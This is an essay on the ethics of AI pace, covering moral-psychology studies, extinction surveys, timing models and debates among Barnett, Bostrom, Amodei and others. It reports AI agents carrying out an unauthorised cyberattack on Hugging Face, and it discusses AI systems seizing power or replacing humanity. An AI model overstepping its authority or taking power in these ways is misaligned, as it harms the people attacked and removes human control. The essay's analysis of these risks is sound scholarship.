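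Later experiments give better evidence about moral judgements. *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios* (Jamison, Yay and Feldman, 2020) repeated an experiment by Spranca and colleagues. In one of the original scenarios, 10 of 33 people judged a man's behaviour worse when he caused harm by acting than when he caused it by failing to act, and nobody judged the opposite. The 313 participants in the replication rated harmful actions as more immoral than harmful omissions and held the person who acted more responsible, according to FORRT's *Omission and commission in judgment and choice*, an online record of replications. The smallest of these differences was 0.45 standard deviations.

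In *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (2021), Feldman's group then combined 21 samples from 13 articles. The average effect was also 0.45 standard deviations, though the plausible range ran from 0.14 to 0.77. If ratings follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.45 means that a randomly chosen rating of a harmful action would be harsher than a randomly chosen rating of a harmful omission about 62% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

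The effect was stronger for judgements of morality and blame than for decisions. Someone can therefore blame a doctor more for a death from a vaccine than for one from the disease, and still want the doctor to vaccinate. Similarly, people who would blame an AI company more than a government that ignored an asteroid might still accept the launch of an AI system that made everyone safer.

### How people judge extinction

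Experiments on birds, burns and vaccines may not show what people think about extinction. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, studied this using a comparison from Derek Parfit. They asked people to rank three outcomes, which were no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people and one that kills everyone. Most people ranked them in that order, from best to worst. The researchers then asked those people whether the difference was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third. Someone who thinks losing humanity's future is worse than the deaths of 80% of people should say the difference between the second and third is greater.

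One group read a version about zebras, and another read one about people becoming unable to have children. A third group was reminded that survivors could have a long future, and a fourth was told that survivors would have an extremely happy future.

| Version | British participants who found the step from 80% to 100% worse | American participants |
|---|---|---|
| Basic version | 23% | 19% |
| Zebras die | 44% | 35% |
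| People become infertile | 47% | 29% |
| Reminder of the long future | 50% | 39% |
| Extremely happy future | 77% | 67% |

Most people in the basic version seem to have focused on the deaths, which affects how much extra weight on killing would matter to them. Suppose everyone's deaths are as bad as *L*, the lost future is as bad as *F*, and a catastrophe that kills 80% is as bad as 0.8*L*. Someone who thinks losing the first 80% is worse than losing the remaining 20% and the future must think that 0.8*L* is greater than 0.2*L* + *F*, so *F* is less than 0.6*L*. If they also think a killing is five times as bad as a natural death, a human-imposed extinction is more than 3.5 times as bad as a natural one, compared with 1.04 times in the earlier example of a vast future.

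But one reminder about the future more than doubled the share of people who found the last 20% worse. Many people may therefore not have had a settled view. None of these versions compares a natural extinction with a human-imposed one, so they do not test the claim that the two are equally bad.

Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, surveyed people in the United States and China about extinction in general. Respondents thought a painful extinction would be worse than a painless one. In each sample, 66–70% said that extinction within 100 years would be bad and 7–9% said it would be good. The median American put the chance of extinction this century at 5% but said it would have to be 30% before preventing it became society's highest priority. In China, the medians were 15% and 40%.

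These thresholds were also easy to change. In an experiment with 1,000 Americans, the researchers first asked some participants how likely a disaster killing everyone in a city of a million would have to be before preventing it became the highest priority. Those participants then gave a median threshold of 9.5% for extinction, compared with 20% for everyone else. Yet they were no more willing to put extinction ahead of problems such as healthcare and homelessness. People's answers about the highest acceptable extinction risk from AI might be just as easy to change, and might be a poor predictor of which policies they would support.

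Researchers could test the equal-badness claim directly by describing the same extinction to two groups, telling one that an asteroid caused it and the other that an AI system did. They would need to ask how bad the outcome was separately from whether anyone had acted wrongly. They could also ask which extinction a bystander should prevent if she could prevent only one, since she would not be to blame for either.

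### Whether the difference is a mistake

Consequentialists can argue that people judge human-caused harm more harshly because it makes them angry or because they have a general preference for inaction. If these reactions do not respond to anything morally important, people's judgements are not evidence that the cause of a death matters. This is a *debunking argument*, which tries to undermine a belief by explaining where it came from.

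The philosopher Peter Singer and the psychologist Joshua Greene have made arguments of this kind about trolley cases. Most people would flip a switch to divert the trolley towards one person, but would not push a man off a footbridge to stop it. Greene's brain-scanning research linked this reluctance to emotional responses. Singer suggested that these responses evolved when people could harm one another only at close range. Both think we should not trust the reluctance to push, since it hardly seems to matter morally whether someone kills with his hands or with a switch.

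An instinct against close-range violence may explain why people object to pushing someone off the footbridge, but it cannot explain why they object to launching a dangerous AI system, because the engineers who launch it do not use physical force on anyone.

Ritov and Baron's explanation fits AI better. They think people prefer harmful omissions to harmful actions because those who cause harm by acting usually know more about what they are doing and have worse intentions. People learn to judge actions more harshly and keep doing so even when knowledge and intentions are the same. Rachels similarly suggested that people who think killing is worse than letting die are really reacting to murderers' motives.

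Spranca and colleagues kept the intention the same in both versions of their scenarios, and many people still judged the harmful action worse than the omission. A supporter of Rachels can say that people judge actions more harshly out of habit, even when the reason for the habit no longer applies, while a deontologist can say that they have noticed a real moral difference. The experiments are compatible with both explanations.

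Ritov and Baron also give an argument that does not depend on how people acquired their intuitions. Suppose you must either kill five people or let ten die, all drawn at random from the same population. Everyone in the population is twice as likely to die if you refuse to kill, so everyone should want you to act. They think it is selfish to refuse because you would feel more regret about killing, since that puts your own feelings before other people's lives.

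This argument is strongest when an AI system would remove more extinction risk than it adds over the same period, because both young and old people would then be safer. It is weaker when the benefit is a cure for ageing. A healthy 20-year-old who could wait for a safer system has good reason to oppose a launch today, even if an 85-year-old has good reason to want one.

### Replies to the debunking argument

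The philosopher Selim Berker replied to Singer and Greene that their argument depends on a moral judgement that brain scans cannot supply. A scan might show that people respond to whether a killing involves pushing someone, but not that pushing is morally irrelevant. Similarly, an experiment can show that people object more to deaths from a vaccine than to deaths from a disease. Researchers who call this response a bias are assuming that the cause of death should make no difference, which the experiment cannot show.

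The philosopher Guy Kahane warned that evolutionary explanations could undermine much more than deontology. Evolution presumably also shaped parents' love for their children and the belief that pain is bad. If an evolutionary origin makes a moral belief untrustworthy, welfarists may lose their reasons for thinking that well-being matters. A consequentialist can answer that people know pain is bad from feeling it, regardless of how the belief evolved. But then an evolutionary origin isn't enough to discredit a belief, and a deontologist can also try to defend constraints on other grounds.

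Inconsistent judgements give debunkers a better argument. People sometimes judge a choice differently when the same result is described as lives saved instead of lives lost. *Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald et al., 2021) combined 146 experiments with nearly 50,000 participants and found an average effect of 0.50 standard deviations, which fell to 0.22 after correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive results. Someone whose view of an AI launch changes with the wording must be wrong at least once. But natural and human-caused deaths differ in more than wording, so judging them differently is not inconsistent in this way.

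Outrage may still explain some judgements about badness. In Rudski and colleagues' survey, most people who considered the elderly deaths were more outraged by the carbon monoxide than by the heatwave. If they called the carbon monoxide deaths worse because somebody had been negligent, they may have been judging the negligence more than the deaths. But outrage cannot explain every answer. People were more outraged by the power line than by lightning, by 55 to 16, yet more people in the main survey thought lightning was worse.

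If people who rate human-caused deaths as worse are really expressing blame, consequentialists can reasonably reply that these surveys don't show human-imposed extinction to be a worse outcome. A deontologist can accept that reply and still oppose the launch, because her objection doesn't depend on the outcome being worse.

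## What each side concludes about speeding up or slowing down AI

People who think every death is equally bad and people who think killing is worse than letting die could each favor launching superintelligence soon or waiting for decades. Their choice also depends on how dangerous they think AI is, how quickly it could become safer and how much it would help people. The table gives the natural conclusion of four moral views and the facts that would reverse each conclusion.

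| Moral view | Natural conclusion | What would reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Extinctions are equally bad, and future people count | Wait decades for safer AI | Waiting hardly makes AI safer, or AI systems that replaced us would have lives as valuable as ours |
| Extinctions are equally bad, and only existing people count | Launch now or within about a decade | Disaster is almost certain, or AI would not make lives much longer |
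| Developers must not endanger people, and governments may stop them | Hold back until the risk is very low | A more dangerous rival will launch unless a careful company launches first |
| Developers must not endanger people, and governments must not block a cure | Companies should hold back of their own accord | The risk is so high that companies have no right to proceed, or a ban would leave medical AI alone |

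### If AI systems outlive us

Consequentialists who count future people usually defend delaying AI by arguing that extinction would destroy an enormous future, while waiting a few decades would lose almost none of it. In 2025, Barnett argued that this argument depends on an assumption utilitarians should reject. An asteroid that killed everyone might leave no civilisation, but AI systems that killed everyone could build one. If their lives were as good as the human lives they replaced, most of the future's value would survive. Barnett thinks people who still count this as the loss of the whole future give special weight to the human species.

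Binder's timing model can show how good the AI civilisation would have to be to justify an earlier launch. Suppose it would be worth a fraction *v* of the human future it replaced. A failed launch would then lose only 1 − *v* of that future, and the threshold for launching would rise to

*p* = *m*/[(*m* + *r*)(1 − *v*)].

This example again assumes a starting risk of 50%, safety progress of 10% a year and a non-AI extinction risk of 7% a century. The best wait is 41 years if an AI civilisation would be worth nothing, 34 years if it would be worth half as much as ours, and 19 years if it would be worth 90% as much. Launching immediately is best only if an AI civilisation would be worth about 99% as much as ours.

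Barnett does not claim to know *v*. He thinks an AI civilisation might be much better or much worse than ours, and that we should not assume either without evidence. One critic replied that he could not shift the burden of proof by calling his opponents speciesist. If there is an even chance that AI systems would have no feelings, their civilisation would have to be twice as good as ours in the other half of cases for *v* to average one. That is possible, since computers might support far more minds than Earth can feed. But uncertainty about *v* is also a reason to wait and find out. On the impersonal view, a year's delay loses about 0.07% of the future at Ord's level of risk, whereas nobody could undo the replacement of humanity.

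Barnett also compares replacement by AI with the ordinary replacement of one generation by the next. This comparison leaves out that the AI systems would have killed the older generation. He accepts that this would be a disaster for the people killed, so he considers the interests of people now alive. He thinks speeding up AI is better for them if the extinction risk is fairly low, say below 15%, but agrees that delay makes sense if the risk is above about 50%.

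AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026) accepts much of what Barnett says about utilitarianism and treats it as a reason to keep utilitarians from steering AI. If AI systems could get more pleasure than humans from the same resources, a utilitarian who wants to maximize total well-being should give the resources to them. The essay cites a paper by Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom that describes a compromise in which such systems would get 99.99% of resources and humans the rest. It warns that if the public voted to keep humans in control, utilitarian employees might release AI systems anyway to create a happier universe. It objects to the possible outcome and to a few people gambling with everyone's future without their consent.

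The evidence that employees would do this is thin. The essay cites researcher Andrew Critch's estimate that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because AI would be morally superior. It also lists personal ties between AI company staff and effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. But it says perhaps none of the people it names would endorse extinction. One of them, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, called for slower AI progress three days after the essay appeared.

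The essay recommends *Eigenism*, the view that people should care about others in proportion to how closely connected they are. This would rule out sacrificing one's family to make distant AI systems happy, but it would not always favour caution. A woman whose father is dying, for example, might want AI to cure him as soon as possible.

### Saving people who are alive now

The investor Marc Andreessen argued for faster AI development in his 2023 "Techno-Optimist Manifesto". He wrote that any slowdown would lead to deaths that AI could have prevented, and he called such deaths "a form of murder" (Fortune, 2023).

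Andreessen claims that slowing AI causes preventable deaths, and he calls those deaths a form of murder. A consequentialist can agree that a patient's death is as bad as a murder victim's, but it does not follow that whoever delayed the cure is a murderer. If we counted every preventable death as murder, we would also have to count the deaths that AI could cause. A launch with a 10% chance of killing everyone causes 800 million deaths on average. The day after Andreessen made his claim, a writer in Fortune (2023) asked about the lives that AI could end.

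About 0.8% of humanity dies each year. Even if AI would have prevented all of those deaths, delaying it by a year saves lives on balance if the delay lowers the extinction risk by more than about 0.8 percentage points. If safety improvements cut the risk by a tenth each year, the delay does so whenever the starting risk is above roughly 8%. The median estimate among AI researchers in the latest AI Impacts survey was 10%, although that figure includes permanent disempowerment. So someone who shares Andreessen's concern for patients and accepts an estimate of that size has a reason to slow AI down a little.

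404 Media accused Andreessen of attacking a straw man, and the second Fortune article asked whether anyone seriously wanted to slow AI in science and medicine. That reply was better in 2023 than it is now, because some people today want to slow all of the most capable systems, including any that might discover drugs.

Bostrom's advice to develop AI quickly and pause briefly before releasing it is much more careful than Andreessen's. Bostrom warns that a launch date that is good in theory may be impossible to achieve in practice. A pause might drive the work into secret military programmes or to less cooperative countries. If chips and algorithms kept improving during the pause, AI might advance explosively once it ended. Enforcing a pause might also require a dangerous amount of surveillance and control.

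An otherwise useful pause would be a mistake only if these dangers were quite likely. Suppose the risk of extinction from AI is 20% today, and a ten-year pause would lower it to 7% but might instead let a careless developer take the lead with a system that carried a 30% risk. Leaving other risks aside, the pause would make extinction less likely as long as its chance of backfiring was below about 57%.

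In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström argues that Bostrom should not have presented his calculations as he did. He calls the restriction to people now alive "a kind of deniability clause". If anyone complains that the advice is reckless, Bostrom can say that he was only working out what one moral view implies. Bostrom does write that his analysis supports no policy on its own, but he then offers a slogan for readers who want a practical conclusion. In a note to the online version, he says that he set aside the analysis for future generations and that it "might never get done". Häggström argues that researchers are responsible for what they choose to study first, especially if there may be no time for the rest. That is a fair criticism of Bostrom's priorities, though it doesn't show that any of the numbers are wrong.

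More fundamentally, Häggström doubts that ordinary people would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for living to 1,000. If he is right, launching at a higher risk for their own good would be paternalistic. He has no survey to support this guess, but it would greatly change Bostrom's results. If people would accept at most a 1% risk, and AI risk started at 50% and fell by a tenth each year, they would have to wait about 37 years, nearly as long as the 41 years that would be best for humanity as a whole. But many would die before the launch, and some might accept a higher risk once they realised this.

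He also thinks developers should have the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and he criticises Bostrom for saying nothing about consent.

Yudkowsky and Soares favor the opposite policy from Andreessen's mainly because they think superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone. As Bostrom describes their plan, countries would indefinitely ban advanced AI, the computing infrastructure it needs and research into better algorithms. At a 99% risk, launching superintelligence would be the worse choice even by Bostrom's simplest calculation, because people would live only 14 more years on average, compared with 40 if nobody ever launched it. Yudkowsky and Soares can therefore argue for a ban without claiming that killing is worse than letting die, and someone who puts the risk at 10% can reject the ban without disagreeing with them about ethics.

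They also seem to want superintelligence eventually. Bostrom reports that they suggest creating a team of genetically engineered geniuses to help humanity build it safely after a very long delay. So they too think waiting could make AI safer, but they expect the wait to be much longer than most AI companies do.

### What the employees' letter asks for

People who think developers must not endanger others face the problem that a developer who slows down may be overtaken by a less careful rival. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies wrote in an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", that AI might soon improve faster than people can understand or control it, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the labs' situation to a prisoner's dilemma,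 in which each side does better by competing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither competed.

The letter asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a deliberate slowdown. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, stresses that it does not call for a slowdown now. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter.

The letter argues mainly from outcomes, but its signatories gave several kinds of reasons. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that people must coordinate to survive. His colleague Jason Wolfe appealed to something closer to consent, saying that democratic processes rather than individual companies should decide the pace of AI. Dean Ball, also at OpenAI, said that failing to plan for a slowdown would be negligent, a claim about responsibility. Another OpenAI employee sympathised with people who want AI to end death and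 disease, and promised to fight a permanent pause. They could all sign because preparing to slow down does not delay any cure.

Supporting such an effort also answers part of the objection to launching first, since a company with a dangerous rival should try to stop both companies before launching. But a signature doesn't excuse what the company does while it waits for governments to act. We also can't infer much about the industry as a whole from a signature. By a count that Mowshowitz quotes, about 10% of Anthropic's employees and about 3% of OpenAI's had signed soon after the letter appeared.

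Nate Soares thought the letter was much too mild. He pointed out that some experts put the chance of AI destroying civilisation at 2–20% and others at over 90%. If engineers disagreed like this about whether a bridge would collapse, he said, officials would close it immediately, and nobody would begin a joint statement by praising its potential to improve commutes. A defender of early launch could answer that closing a bridge rarely leads to many deaths, while delaying a cure for ageing might lead to hundreds of millions. But nobody could avoid a superintelligence the way drivers who distrust a bridge can take another road.

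### Amodei's case for a slower pace

In September, Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for companies to improve their models more slowly. He takes seriously the harm delay can do, and mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He writes that not building AI would deprive humanity of its benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian governments, while building it too fast would be "reckless". His objection to not building AI is about outcomes, while calling haste "reckless" also judges how developers ought to behave.

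According to Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace*, Amodei changed his mind because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors and OpenAI's agents had carried out an unauthorised cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face. He proposed that each leading company let outside evaluators work inside it with access similar to an employee's. The evaluators could also check the company's estimate of its own risk. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian states.

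*Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, in The Indian Express, reports that Amodei thought even "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk. If safety improvements cut the risk by a tenth each year, a two-year delay would lower a 10% risk to about 8%. If safety instead improves in a rapid burst once developers can study a finished system, as Bostrom imagines, a 16-month delay would lower it to 5%. Either delay would save more people now alive than it would lose, because all deaths worldwide over two years amount to about 1.6% of humanity. So at this level of risk, a short slowdown makes sense even to someone who counts only existing people and thinks every death is equally bad.

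Neither Amodei nor OpenAI's Sam Altman signed the 2023 open letter that asked companies to pause training of their most powerful systems for at least six months. The Indian Express' *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* quotes Amodei's explanation that the models of that time could not act coherently in the world. Bostrom similarly warns that if people pause too early, they may decide the pause was pointless and refuse to pause again when it would help. In 2026, Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis supported Amodei's proposal.

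Governments were less enthusiastic about a slowdown. Alberto Romero reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected one, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese newspaper *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI and keep China out of decisions about governing AI. Trump argued from outcomes for his own country, like the government in Binder's model that uses its own risk of defeat as the background risk. The Chinese complaint is partly about consent, since American companies were proposing limits for everyone.

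In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the risk of disaster from AI depends heavily on what developers and governments do, rather than being fixed like the odds of a dice roll. He therefore thinks people should ask how to build AI as well as whether to build it. Timing models already partly account for this, because in them research and care reduce the risk. But his argument also supports the stricter test that Hansson's factory example suggests, which compares launching now with launching later and more safely.

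Amodei still opposes a complete pause, which he considers impractical and undesirable. He fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first, and he believes companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

The forecaster Eli Lifland disagreed the next day in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). He argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the United States' lead over China. He therefore wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused and seemed determined to race, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing to it.

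Both men accept that a dangerous rival can justify continuing to develop AI. They disagree about how quickly research can make AI safe, and about whether the United States should stop first to show China it is serious. A constraint on endangering people gives some support to Lifland's plan to try to stop the rival before racing it. But if a pause let a less careful developer take the lead, the people the constraint protects would be in greater danger.

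### When the ban itself may do harm

Barnett thinks a government that forces companies to slow medical progress harms patients, like the gunman in his example who stops a surgeon. Someone could agree with him and also think that companies must not endanger everyone. This person would welcome a voluntary slowdown but need a special justification for a compulsory one.

Governments have already delayed some AI models. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of another after officials assessed its capabilities. By McMahan's rule, taking away a model that doctors already use to treat patients would be close to pulling away the firefighter's net, but it is harder to describe preventing a company from training a future model as harm.

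Barnett concedes that his case for speeding up AI relies largely on the risk being low. He disagrees with other forecasters partly about what counts as a disaster. He objects to AI systems seizing power by violence, but thinks it would probably be good, or at least acceptable, if people gradually handed power to them through law and trade. Survey estimates of the chance of extinction *or* permanent disempowerment may therefore include outcomes he does not fear.

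He also thinks a pause would not make a violent takeover much less likely. This belief alone could support his conclusion. If waiting did nothing to reduce the risk, Bostrom's 97% threshold for launching would apply. But if waiting a year removes a tenth of the risk, a one-year delay saves lives on balance even when the risk is only 10%. Judging whether a ban would harm patients more than it protected them therefore requires evidence about how much safety research can achieve in that time.

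A narrower ban would do less harm. In their letter, the employees ask for tools to pace "automated AI development", meaning AI systems that build better AI systems. Rules aimed at that work could still let researchers use existing models to design drugs. But the rules would slow medical progress somewhat if the next generation of general models were the best at designing drugs, as Amodei hopes. On this view, the government would then have to show that those models were so dangerous that their makers had no right to build them yet.
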